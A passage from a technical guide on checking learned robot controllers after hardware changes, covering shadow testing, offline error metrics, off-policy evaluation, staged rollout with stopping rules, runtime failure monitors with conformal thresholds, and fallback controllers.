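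SureSim can give a valid estimate even if the simulator does not model the change, as long as the paired trials use the changed robot. Suppose the simulator predicts 90 percent success for an arm with worn gears that actually succeeds 60 percent of the time. The paired trials will show a difference of about 30 points, and the correction will remove it on average. Pairs recorded before the wear would not correct this error. If the wear causes failures in situations where the simulated robot succeeds easily, simulated and real results will correlate weakly, and simulation will save few or no real trials. The operator can check this by comparing the two variances after the first few dozen pairs, before running thousands of simulations.

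## What can shadow testing show, and what does it miss?

Shadow testing shows whether a candidate controller can process a robot's live sensor data and produce plausible commands in time. Unlike a simulator, it uses the changed robot's real images, noise and delays, so nobody has to model the change first. It can't show whether the candidate would complete the task, because the candidate's commands never move the robot.

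### How the test works

Suppose developers have retrained the policy for the bin-picking arm with the replaced wrist camera. The old policy, or a person with a remote control, continues to drive the arm. At each step the retrained policy receives the same images, joint readings and instruction, with the same time stamps, and computes the command it would send. The software logs this command but doesn't pass it to the motors. Engineers then review the moments when the two controllers disagreed most.

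The candidate's commands must stay blocked even if its software malfunctions. *Shadow Mode / Dual-Stack Implementation for Progressive AI Deployment*, an unreviewed online guide for vehicle developers, recommends sending the candidate's commands on a separate channel, using a gatekeeper program that passes on only the active controller's commands, and running the candidate in a container with no access to the motor hardware. It also recommends limiting the candidate's share of processor time and memory. Without that limit, the candidate could slow the active controller and make the test itself hazardous.

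### Faults that a shadow test finds well

A shadow test is good at finding input faults. A new camera driver may swap the red and blue channels or drop frames, and updated software may report angles in degrees when the policy takes radians. These faults often make the candidate's commands erratic or constant, which is easy to spot in the log.

The test also measures delay under real working conditions. At 50 commands a second, the candidate has 20 ms for each one. If it takes 12 ms on average but more than 20 ms in 1 percent of steps, it misses a deadline about every two seconds. A short bench test that reports only the average would miss this. Shadow testing can also reveal crashes and memory leaks, which may take days to appear, because the candidate can run for a week without disturbing production.

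Engineers can check many of the shadow controller's commands without comparing them with the active controller's. A joint target beyond the joint's range is wrong whatever the active controller did, and so is a jump of 40 degrees between successive commands. A week of shadow testing in production also covers evening light, full bins and reflective parts, which a morning of trials might miss.

Shadow testing reveals less about motors and gears. If a gearbox is worn, the log records how the arm responded to the active controller's commands. The candidate's commands never reached the gearbox, so their effect is unknown.

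### Scoring disagreement

Two controllers can disagree even when both are right. One may pick the part on the left of a bin and the other the part on the right. On a walking robot, they may step with different legs at a given moment, so their joint targets differ almost all the time even if both would walk well.

Counting matches with a single recorded action can therefore rank a worse policy above a better one. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate computer screens, gives an example that applies equally to robots. Two actions are valid at a given point, but the recording contains only one of them. Policy A chooses the recorded action 20 percent of the time and the other valid action 70 percent of the time, so it succeeds in 90 percent of attempts. Policy B chooses the recorded action 40 percent of the time and the other valid action 10 percent of the time, so it succeeds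 in 50 percent of attempts but gets twice Policy A's matching score.

A better review judges each command by its likely consequences. Choosing a different part is harmless if the arm can reach it, but a path through the side of the bin is an error. The reviewers shouldn't know which controller produced which command. They should also examine a random sample of cases where the controllers agree, because both may make the same mistake.

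For large logs, an automatic score can concentrate on the moments that decide the task. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, count errors only in short intervals such as a grasp or an insertion, which a vision-language model finds in the recordings. They also allow for small differences in timing. If $\hat a_p$ is the policy's action at step $p$ and $a_q$ the expert's action at step $q$, the error is

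$$\ell = \min_{P}\; \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p,q)\in P}\|\hat a_p - a_q\|^2, \qquad |p-q|\le w$$

where $P$ is a way of pairing the steps in order and $w$ is the largest time difference allowed. A policy that closes the gripper one step late then receives little or no penalty.

Huang and colleagues tested the score on 27 policies in simulation. Its rank correlation with success was −0.87, compared with −0.61 for ordinary error averaged over whole recordings. The ideal is −1, because lower error should go with higher success. When the policies differed only in how much training data they had, ordinary error ranked them almost backwards (+0.90), while the new score gave −0.70. They do not claim that the score can replace trials. It also relies on expert recordings, and in a shadow test the active controller takes the expert's place.

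### Situations the candidate never meets

Suppose that at every step of a shadow test, the candidate proposes moving the gripper 3 mm too far to the left. The active controller moves the gripper correctly, so the next image shows it in the right place. After 50 steps, the log contains 50 differences of 3 mm. If the candidate were in control, it might correct the drift as soon as it appeared, or the gripper might end up 15 cm off course. The log can't show which would happen, because none of its images shows the gripper off course.

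The imitation-learning bound described earlier limits how much worse things can get. Let each wrong step cost 1, and let the candidate err in 1 percent of steps on average (ε = 0.01) over a task of 50 steps (T = 50):

$$T\varepsilon = 0.5, \qquad T^2\varepsilon = 25$$

If errors did not compound, the candidate would average half a wrong step per task. The shadow log shows this same rate because the active controller keeps the robot on course. When the candidate is in control, the bound allows an average of up to 25 wrong steps, which is half the task.

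The average number of wrong steps reaches the bound of 25 when all the errors fall on the first step and the robot never recovers. An average error rate of 1 percent over 50 steps could mean a 50 percent chance of error at the first step and none later. Each of those errors makes all 50 steps wrong, so the average is 0.5 × 50 = 25. If errors are equally likely at every step and the robot never recovers, the average is about 11 wrong steps. If it recovers quickly, the average stays close to 0.5. The shadow log contains about the same number of errors in all three cases.

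People near the robot are another source of mismatch. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a paper on robots that offer help without being asked, points out that a fixed recording of a person can't include that person's reactions to the robot's mistakes. A worker who sees the arm reach for the wrong part may move the part away, creating a scene neither controller has encountered.

### How well logged errors predict success

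Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared policies' errors on 25 recorded demonstrations, none used in training, with their results in 930 trials on an SO-101 arm that had to put a ball in a basket. The test on recordings resembles a shadow test because the policy's output had no effect on the next image.

Across the kinds of policy, ranking by lowest error gave nearly the reverse of ranking by success rate. A version of Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by removing noise in small steps, had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials. In 96 percent of trials the arm never left its starting pose. The recordings could not reveal this failure, because the person who made them always started moving. This is close to the worst case of the bound, in which a single mistake at the first step makes the whole task fail.

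Part of the reversal comes from the measurement, because Cowling scored each policy over the number of steps it carries out before planning again, and errors grow with that number. But error also did not predict success between SmolVLA and π0.5, which used the same number of steps. Their errors were almost equal, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38 percent of trials and π0.5 in 73 percent. Once the arm had started, their success rates were 71 and 73 percent.

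A shadow test would also miss this failure to start if the active controller always starts promptly. Cowling proposes adding a check that gives the policy images of the arm at rest and tests whether its commands would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet shown that this check predicts whether the arm will start in real use. The results come from one task on one arm, and the light was dimmer than in the recordings, which probably made the failure more common.

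Cowling also cites research in which policies with access to past observations learned to repeat the previous action. Such a policy could look excellent in shadow testing because the active controller's movements usually change little from one step to the next, so copying the last movement would match the next one most of the time. If the policy were in control, it would have only its own last movement to copy.

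In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for a better measure. They ran about 1,700 real trials with 281 policies they had trained for a robot hand that grasps and inserts a network cable connector. Five of the 67 measures computed from recordings reliably tracked success at insertion, but only within one family of policies. All five reflected how short and smooth the planned movement was. None tracked success at grasping, plausibly because grasps fail at first contact, which recorded images don't reproduce.

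In two papers, models with lower error on recordings did succeed more often. In *HEIR* (2026), the model with the lowest error succeeded in 68 percent of trials on 20 real tasks, the next in 60 percent and the last in 37 percent. *The Great March 100* (2026) reports the same pattern across three models. Three models would fall into the right order by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence that error on recordings predicts success. In the SIMPLER study, simulated trials tracked real success closely, but action error on recordings had an average correlation of only 0.31 with real success, according to the survey *Physical AI*.

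Logged errors are still useful for finding a broken training run or the wrong input files, since both stand out clearly from normal runs. Choosing between two working policies requires trials in which each controls the robot.

### Estimating success from another controller's records

Off-policy evaluation tries to calculate how well a candidate would have performed from attempts that another controller made. The classic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded attempts that the candidate would have been likely to produce. With $R_i$ for the result of attempt $i$, the estimate is

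$$\hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})}\right)R_i$$

The product grows or shrinks fast. If the candidate is 1.2 times as likely as the old controller to choose each recorded action, the attempt's weight after 50 steps is $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100. If it is 0.8 times as likely, the weight is about 0.00001. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 has a weight of 9,100 and the others have a weight of 1. By a common measure, the effective sample size of the 1,000 attempts is then about 1.2.

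Importance sampling also requires an old controller that varies its actions. If a conventional controller always gives the same command in the same situation, there is no record of what a different command would have done. According to *Physical AI*, the estimates improve when the old and new controllers behave alike. A policy retrained for changed hardware should often behave differently from the old one, which makes the estimates less reliable in the cases where the operator most needs them.

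*Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, 2019) describes an early Google method that ranks policies without these weights. It assumes that every attempt either succeeds or fails, and that the robot and objects respond to an action the same way each time. An action is then "effective" if success is still possible afterwards, or "catastrophic" if failure is certain.

Every action in a successful attempt must have been effective. In a failed attempt, nobody knows which action was catastrophic, so the method leaves all of them unlabelled. A good candidate's Q-function, which estimates the future reward from each action, should give high values to effective actions and low values to catastrophic ones. The method uses the partly labelled data to estimate how well the candidate's Q-function separates the two.

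The Google team scored 15 grasping policies this way and then tested them on real arms, where they succeeded in 17 to 91 percent of trials. *Physical AI* gives the rank correlation between score and success as 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the standard Q-learning error. Similar candidates would be harder to rank than these policies, whose success rates varied widely. The score isn't a success rate, so an operator can't compare it with a pass mark. The method can't score policies trained by behaviour cloning, because they have no Q-function. A worn gearbox may also respond differently to the same command, which breaks one of the method's assumptions.

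### How automated driving uses shadow tests

Tesla announced a "shadow mode" for its cars in 2016. Teslarati, a news site about the company, reported that the software would log when Autopilot would have acted and compare this with what happened. In a letter to California's vehicle regulator, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in February 2018, Tesla wrote that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were running features in shadow mode. It had not tested any cars in autonomous mode on California's public roads during the reporting year. The letter is evidence that Tesla used shadow testing, but not that the results predicted how well the features would drive.

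*Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021) develops a more ambitious version called Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation. A person or an earlier automated system drives the real car. A virtual car receives the real sensor data and carries out its own decisions in a virtual world. Its position soon differs from the real car's, so the software recalculates where other road users are relative to the virtual car. Two settings control how long each virtual car runs and how often a new one starts. A measure of danger triggers a closer look at critical moments. *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) extends the approach to safety assessment during operation.

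With this method, the candidate's inputs reflect some consequences of its own actions, but other drivers still react only to the real car. The same idea would be harder to apply to a robot arm. Software can recalculate a box's position relative to a virtual gripper, but once that gripper closes on the box, the real sensor data no longer show what would happen next.

Developers can also create artificial images from positions the real car didn't occupy. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this for positions near the recorded path. Its scores explained about 80 percent of the variation in results from full simulation, compared with 70 percent for the best earlier method that used recordings alone. A simpler measure, distance from the recorded path, does not reliably correlate with performance when the system is driving, according to earlier work cited in *Do Open-Loop Metrics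 Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

Shadow testing works better for components that only observe. comma.ai, which develops the driver-assistance system openpilot, used it for software that learns the delay between a steering command and the car's response, which varies even between cars of the same model. In *openpilot 0.9.9*, the software estimated the delay without affecting the steering. The company checked the data from users' cars and began using the estimates in the next release, *openpilot 0.10*. The delay depends mostly on the car, so the shadow estimate should remain valid once the system uses it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a policy that chooses the car's path.

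### Shadow mode on robot arms and in training

Research on robot arms also uses the term, with a somewhat different meaning. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) uses "shadow mode" to choose a gain, a single number that adjusts an existing policy's output. The policy processes recorded demonstrations, and a fitted model of the robot estimates the effort and energy its actions would require. The developers then repeated the calculation with the policy in control for five episodes per task, and the resulting gains were within 0.05 of those from the recordings. Estimates of average effort over many actions may therefore still hold when the policy is in control, even where estimates of success do not. But because this shadow mode uses recordings, it can't expose a fault in a live camera.

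Training in shadow mode differs from shadow testing in that the learned controller sometimes drives. In *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, Gassert and Althoff (2024) combine a learning agent with an existing controller. At each step, one version of their method carries out whichever of the two proposed actions has the higher estimated future reward. They tested the approach on a simulated point that had to reach a goal in a square. The existing controller headed straight for the goal and got stuck behind obstacles, so the agent had room to improve on it.

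As training continues, the agent takes over in more situations, and its mistakes have real effects. An operator who reads that a policy "ran in shadow mode" therefore needs to know whether its commands reached the motors. If they did, the robot needs the same precautions as in any other trial.

### When the hardware change has impaired the old controller

Comparing a candidate with the old controller makes sense only if the old controller still works. In the earlier example, the knocked camera makes the old policy reach 5 cm to one side of each part, while a candidate retrained for the new angle reaches for the part itself. The log records a 5 cm disagreement at every pick, and a score based on agreement would favour a candidate that repeats the old policy's mistake.

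The impaired controller also produces unrepresentative data. If it misses nearly every grasp, the log contains many images of an empty gripper and few of a part being carried to the fixture. The candidate may then seem to have passed a long test even though little of that test covered the second half of the task.

For a planned camera change, the technician can avoid the problem by temporarily mounting the new camera beside the old one. The old policy controls the robot using the old camera, while the candidate receives images from the new one. After an accident, a person can steer the arm, or a slow scripted routine can move it between measured positions. Engineers can also score the candidate's command against the part's measured position instead of another controller's command.

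None of these remedies helps much when a motor or gearbox has changed. A person steering the arm watches the affected joint and compensates for it, but the candidate may not make the same correction. The operator then learns more from a brief supervised trial than from another week of shadow testing.

### Giving the candidate control in stages

The candidate's actions first affect its later observations when it controls the robot under supervision. Short periods of control limit how far errors can compound. At the same 1 percent error rate, shortening the period from 50 steps to 10 lowers the bound from 25 to 1. The operator can let the candidate perform only the approach, then the approach and grasp, and finally the whole task.

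After that, a few robots run the candidate in normal production, and the rest of the fleet follows in batches. The first few should include both worn and new machines, because a candidate that works on the newest robots may fail on the oldest. A repair to a single robot doesn't need this staged rollout unless other robots will receive the same part.

The team needs to write down a stopping rule for each stage before that stage begins. These rules would suit the picking arm if it normally succeeds 95 percent of the time and needs staff to intervene twice per 1,000 picks.

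| Stage | Protection | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Commands blocked | The candidate crashes, exceeds a joint limit, or sends more than 1 command in 10,000 late |
| Supervised control | Reduced speed, person at the stop button | Any harmful failure, or 4 failed picks in the first 20 |
| Five robots | Staff nearby, separate safety functions | Any harmful failure, or 20 interventions in a day across the five |
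| Fleet, in batches | Separate safety functions, pause between batches | Any harmful failure, or an intervention rate twice the normal one in a batch |

The limits should catch bad versions quickly without stopping good ones too often. A candidate that succeeds on 95 percent of picks has only a 1.6 percent chance of failing at least 4 of its first 20, while one that succeeds on 70 percent has an 89 percent chance of doing so. At 1,000 picks a day each, the five robots would be expected to need 10 interventions a day between them. A new version no worse than the old one would reach 20 interventions in a day about once in 290 days. If the true intervention rate had doubled, the team would have a 53 percent chance of stopping the new version on any one day and about a 90 percent chance of stopping it within three days.

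These figures assume that failures are independent, but one jammed bin could cause several failures and trigger a stop by itself. Passing these limits also doesn't show that the candidate is as good as the old controller. Showing that takes the much larger number of trials described earlier. When a rule triggers a stop, the operator needs something else to run, and the old controller may no longer work on the changed hardware.

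comma.ai stages some features by letting drivers choose. In *openpilot 0.10*, the new learned control of acceleration and braking ran only in the optional Experimental mode. The standard Chill mode still used a conventional method for following the car ahead, and the company planned to move the learned version there in a later release. Drivers who choose an experimental mode may be more attentive than others, so a low rate of problems among them may not carry over to everyone else. A robot operator can avoid this bias by choosing the first robots at random within each hardware version.

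## How can a robot detect that its controller is no longer reliable?

A robot can detect many controller failures with a runtime monitor, which checks the robot's hardware and watches for unfamiliar sensor readings, erratic commands and stalled tasks during operation. No current monitor is guaranteed to catch every failure, and many raise enough false alarms to be a nuisance in production. A monitor's alarm limits come from runs on the robot in its normal configuration, so a new camera or gripper can invalidate the monitor as well as the policy.

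An operator needs a monitor that raises an alarm in time to stop a bad run and also shows when failures have become more common. A single failure is not enough to show that the controller has become less reliable, because a policy that normally succeeds 95 percent of the time will fail, on average, one run in 20 with nothing wrong with the robot.

### Checking the hardware

The most direct check on a camera uses a printed marker at a known point, such as the robot's base. Software calculates the marker's expected position in the image, $\hat u$, detects its actual position, $u$, and compares the error $\|u-\hat u\|$ with a limit. In an image 1,280 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a 3-degree camera turn moves a marker near the centre by about 58 pixels. A 0.1-degree turn moves it by about 2 pixels, and marker software can usually locate a corner to within one pixel. The check takes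 a second or two, so the robot can run it before every batch of work. The robot needs several markers at different distances to tell a turn from a sideways shift.

To check its motors, the robot can replay a recorded movement before each batch of work. The movement should include a pause, a fast stretch and some joint reversals to reveal an added load, a weak motor or backlash. A walking robot can't stop for a test movement, so its software has to compare predicted and measured motion at every step, and may have only a fraction of a second to react before the robot falls.

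Joint readings can't reveal an incorrect encoder zero or a longer gripper. The arm can check for both by touching a fixed pin or by holding a gripper-mounted marker in front of the scene camera.

Hardware checks are independent of the policy and often identify the faulty part, but they don't show whether the policy still works.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A moved camera produces images unlike those from earlier successful runs, and several monitors measure the difference. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use a method called random network distillation. The policy's image encoder turns each observation $o$ into a list of numbers, which go into two further networks. One network, $g$, keeps its random starting weights. The researchers train the other, $f$, to copy the output of $g$ on successful runs. The score is the copying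 error:

$$s(o) = \|f(o) - g(o)\|$$

Because $f$ was trained only on observations from successful runs, its error tends to grow when an observation is unfamiliar. The distance score used to predict failures from edited images works on a similar principle, but the error of $f$ is calculated while the robot works.

Such a score can react to a moved camera or a visibly different gripper on the first image, before the arm moves, but it reacts to a worn motor only after the arm ends up somewhere unusual.

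The main weakness of novelty monitors is that they raise false alarms, because policies often succeed in unfamiliar situations. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tested this in simulation with two mobile robots that had to close a box. When the box had new dimensions, the policy still succeeded in 41 percent of runs, but three monitors that compared image features with those from normal runs flagged every one of these successes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports a similar problem on real robots, where Römer and colleagues' novelty score flagged 60 percent of successful runs.

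In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) raised the scene camera by 10 cm partway through four simulated tasks to simulate a bump. One policy's success rate fell from 98 to 84 percent at moving a can and from 77 to 53 percent at assembling a tool frame. The researchers compared several failure scores by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50 percent. Even with the best score chosen separately for each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on a real two-armed robot.

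### Inconsistent or uncertain actions

Many policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first part and then plan again. Successive plans therefore overlap, and a policy that is working well should not keep changing its mind about the overlapping steps. Agia and colleagues' monitor, Sentinel, measures how much it does. At each planning step the policy generates a large batch of possible plans. If $P_i$ is the distribution of the overlapping actions in one batch and $Q_{i+1}$ the distribution of the same actions in the next, the score after $j$ comparisons is

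$$\eta_j = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D(P_i, Q_{i+1})$$

where $D$ is a distance between distributions, such as the MMD used to fit Spot's simulator. Comparing whole distributions matters because a policy may have two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and two single plans could differ for that reason alone.

Römer and colleagues instead use entropy to measure how spread out the plans are at one moment. A policy whose plans scatter over the whole range is uncertain, but one whose plans cluster tightly around a few options is probably choosing between sensible alternatives. They don't use variance because it is also high when a policy has two clear options far apart.

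These scores can detect any change of camera, dynamics or body that makes the policy's planned movements unsteady, usually within a few planning steps. They miss a policy that is consistently wrong. If a knocked camera makes a policy reach 5 cm to the left of every part, it may plan that movement as steadily as a correct policy would plan the right one. In simulated tests dominated by steady but unsuccessful behaviour, Agia and colleagues' consistency score caught only 44 percent of failures.

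Generating many plans also takes time. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step for the consistency score with 256 plans, and about 0.04 seconds for a learned score that needs no extra plans. The problem is worse for large VLAs; according to *SAFE* (2025), generating ten plans instead of one made π0 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

### Lack of progress

A timer is the simplest progress monitor. If a pick normally takes 8 seconds and the robot hasn't finished after 15, something has gone wrong. Timers are very easy to add and can catch failures caused by any kind of change, but they detect failures late and miss cases where the robot finishes on time but puts the part in the wrong place.

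Sentinel adds a vision-language model that uses the task description, the elapsed time and the video so far to judge whether the robot is on course. The video is essential, since GPT-4o flagged every run of the simulated box-closing task as a failure when given only a single image. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer questions about video, which is acceptable for a stalled arm but too slow for a falling robot. Newer models may well answer faster, but they still can't detect a lack of progress until it is visible.

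The table summarises what each signal should detect. The entries on dynamics and body changes are inferred from how the signals work. The experiments by Agia, Römer and Xu and their colleagues tested changes to objects, scenes, starting positions and the camera, but not a worn motor or a replacement gripper.

| Signal | Moved camera | Changed dynamics | Changed body | Earliest alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
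| Hardware check | Yes, with known points in view | Load, weak motors, backlash | Length, with a reference point | Before the task |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Often | Once the robot reaches unusual positions | If the new part is visible | First image |
| Inconsistent or uncertain actions | If the policy hesitates | If the policy hesitates | If the policy hesitates | After a few plans |
| Lack of progress | If the task stalls | If the task stalls | If the task stalls | Seconds after the stall, or at the time limit |

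### Setting the alarm threshold

The monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds its threshold. Most of these monitors set the threshold with conformal prediction, using only successful runs. This avoids staging realistic failures, which can damage the robot.

Suppose an engineer records 99 successful runs on the normal robot and keeps the highest score from each. For a false-alarm target α and $n$ runs, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these scores, where

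$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 runs and a 5 percent target, $k = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the engineer sets the threshold at the 95th smallest score. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5 percent chance of happening.

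With 19 runs the formula gives $k = 19$, so the threshold is the largest score. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets its thresholds this way for real and simulated tasks. With fewer than 19 runs, no recorded score is high enough for a 5 percent guarantee. Agia and colleagues had ten normal runs for their real-robot test, so even the largest score guarantees only about 9 percent.

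The 5 percent is an average over the sets of runs that the engineer might have recorded. For a particular set of 99 runs, the true false-alarm rate is usually between about 2 and 9 percent. For a set of 19, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being above 14.6 percent. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which monitors the objects in the scene, leaves out the small correction for the number of runs, so it describes its error level as approximate.

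The guarantee requires the new run to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them, so it does not cover a run with a knocked camera. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which tests a monitor for a two-armed robot, also lists hardware wear and sensor drift among the reasons the guarantee does not strictly hold in service. When Xu and colleagues set thresholds with a familiar scene and then gave the real robot a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour, some monitors flagged nearly every successful run.

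Conformal prediction does not guarantee that a monitor will catch failures. If failed runs produce the same scores as successful ones, a monitor with a 5 percent false-alarm rate catches only 5 percent of failures.

### One threshold per run or one per step

Setting a threshold with a 5 percent false alarm rate at every time step causes false alarms in far more than 5 percent of runs, because each step is another chance to exceed the limit. If a run had 50 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92 percent. Real scores change gradually from one step to the next, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5 percent.

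Using the highest score of each run avoids this. The threshold can still vary during the run, which helps because scores are often lower at the start. The engineer averages the scores at each time step, then adds a margin based on the largest deviation from this average anywhere in a run. Römer and colleagues compared the options in five environments, two of them real, with false-alarm targets from 1 to 10 percent. In each case, the monitor raised an alarm only when both the inputs were unfamiliar and the actions were uncertain.

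| Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm, as a share of the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average plus whole-run margin | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| One constant level for the run | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Separate level for each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |

Per-step thresholds caught more failures, and sooner, but they have no guarantee over a whole run and flagged more than a third of the successful runs. The other two options also flagged more successful runs than their targets allowed. This is probably because many test runs had altered objects or starting positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover, and because Römer and colleagues used the same runs to train the novelty score and set the thresholds.

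### Combining signals

Requiring two signals to agree reduces false alarms but misses more failures. With per-step thresholds, Römer and colleagues' monitor caught every failure when either signal could raise an alarm, but it also flagged 95 percent of successful runs. When both signals were required, it caught 91 percent of failures and flagged 35 percent of successful runs, as shown in the table. On the two real tasks, the combined monitor reached a balanced accuracy of 85 percent for folding a rope and 96 percent for pushing a chair. On average, it raised the alarm at 33 percent of the maximum run time for the rope and 27 percent for the chair.

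Sentinel stops the robot if either its consistency score or its vision-language model raises an alarm, which makes sense because the two detect different failures. In one set of simulated tests, the consistency score alone caught 44 percent of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised the detection rate to 93 percent, but it also raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. On the real chair-pushing task, Sentinel caught all ten failures, after 9.6 seconds on average, and wrongly flagged one of ten successful runs. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 69 percent and the false-alarm rate as high as 45 percent.

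*SAFE* instead learns from failures. A small network reads the features in the last layer of a VLA and outputs a failure score, which adds less than a millisecond. On a real Franka arm, π0-FAST attempted 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each. On tasks used in training, a randomly chosen failed run had a higher score than a randomly chosen successful run about 87 percent of the time. On tasks left out of training, the figure was 64 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance. In three of the five test settings, thresholds set on familiar tasks also gave more false alarms than intended on new tasks, which are routine for a robot that accepts written instructions.

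Published detection rates can also overstate how well a monitor works. Failed runs often continue until the time limit, while successful ones end early. *SAFE* points out that a score that only counted elapsed time would then separate the two perfectly, and therefore compares runs over equal lengths of time. Römer and colleagues found the same effect in scores that add up over a whole run and replaced the running total with a sum over the most recent steps.

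The alarm time needs similar care, because an alarm a third of the way through a run may come before or after the mistake. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* measures the delay from the marked start of each failure and includes computing time, which is more useful for designing a stop. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s covers 10 cm in 0.2 seconds, so an alarm half a second after a wrong turn can't prevent a collision 10 cm away. In simulation, *SAFE* often raised an alarm before a person reviewing the video would have intervened. *Foresight* (2026), a monitor that uses a model of how actions change the scene, has also run on a real arm. The paper shows an alarm after the arm fails to pick up a banana and no alarm in a successful run of the same task, but two examples are too few to establish a rate.

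### Needless stops and missed failures

When failures are rare, even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a robot cell makes 1,000 picks per shift and fails on 1 percent of them. A monitor that catches 90 percent of failures and flags 5 percent of successful picks will stop the robot 9 times for real failures and about 50 times for successful picks. About five out of six stops are needless, and staff may start to dismiss alarms without looking.

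A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but it needs more data and misses more failures. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent requires at least 199 normal runs.

Whether a more sensitive monitor is worth having depends on how often the robot fails. Let $p$ be the failure rate, and suppose that the sensitive setting catches an extra share $\Delta_D$ of failures and flags an extra share $\Delta_F$ of successful runs. The number of extra needless stops for each extra failure caught is

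$$\frac{\Delta_F\,(1-p)}{\Delta_D\,p}$$

In Römer and colleagues' test, changing from the whole-run margin to per-step thresholds raised both the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs stopped needlessly by 19 percentage points. At a failure rate of 1 percent, that means 99 extra needless stops for each extra failure caught. The change isn't worthwhile if a failure means a dropped bolt and a stop takes ten seconds, but it may be if the arm is carrying hot glass. If a knocked camera raised the failure rate to 40 percent, there would be only 1.5 extra needless stops for each extra failure caught, assuming both shares stayed the same.

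### Noticing a lasting change

Counting alarms over many runs is a better way to detect a lasting change than reacting to a single alarm. If a monitor normally raises an alarm in 5 percent of runs, and runs are independent, the chance of 12 or more alarms in 100 runs is about 0.4 percent. If the alarm rate rose to 20 percent, that chance would be about 99 percent. If each pick counts as a run, a robot that makes 1,000 picks per eight-hour shift completes 100 runs in less than an hour.

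The normal alarm rate has to be measured over several hundred runs after qualification, because the actual rate may differ from the 5 percent target. If the true rate were 9 percent, about one in five batches of 100 runs would produce at least 12 alarms even with nothing wrong.

Counting alarms is also useful when a novelty score flags every run after a camera moves. The alarms can't show which runs to stop, but an unbroken series of them is strong evidence that something has changed. The operator can then use the hardware checks to find out what changed and run a few supervised trials to see whether the policy still works. Gradual changes such as wear are harder to spot, especially if someone keeps resetting the threshold from recent runs, because the threshold then shifts along with the change.

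### When the monitor fails with the policy

A monitor that uses the policy's camera or internal features can fail for the same reason as the policy. Römer and colleagues' novelty score uses the policy's image encoder, so if that encoder gives a shifted scene nearly the same features as a familiar one, the policy will reach for the wrong place and the score will stay low. *SAFE* also depends on the VLA's features. A separate network trained on the same data can also miss some problems. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes responded mainly to simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the images.

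A second monitor helps much less if it shares the first one's weaknesses. If two monitors each miss 10 percent of failures and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 percent of failures, but if half of each monitor's misses come from a fault in a shared camera, both will miss a little over 5 percent. A force sensor, a second camera on a separate mount, or a switch that confirms the part is in the fixture therefore adds more protection than another score calculated from the same images.

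The monitor has to be requalified whenever something it depends on changes, including the policy's weights if the monitor reads the policy's features. After the wrist camera in the earlier example is replaced, the engineer has to record new successful runs and set the threshold again. Xu and colleagues used 17 to 30 successful runs to set each new threshold on their real robot. The engineer should record these runs only after the policy has passed its own trials. In Xu and colleagues' altered scenes, even the successful runs were often slow and jerky, and setting a threshold from such runs would make poor performance count as normal.

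New successful runs restore the limit on false alarms, but they don't show whether the monitor still catches failures. To test that, the engineer has to cause some failures under supervision, for example by moving a part during the approach, turning the camera a few degrees or adding an undeclared weight. As with success rates, a perfect score in 20 such tests leaves a good deal of doubt, and it is weak evidence about faults nobody thought to stage.

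## What takes over when the learned controller fails?

When a learned controller fails, a simpler fallback controller has to bring the robot to a safe state, or hold it there until a person can help. The fallback must take over while it can still recover the robot, and how much time it has depends on the robot's weight, brakes and motors. A hardware change can therefore invalidate the fallback as well as the learned controller.

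### The Simplex architecture

Many fallback systems follow the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*).

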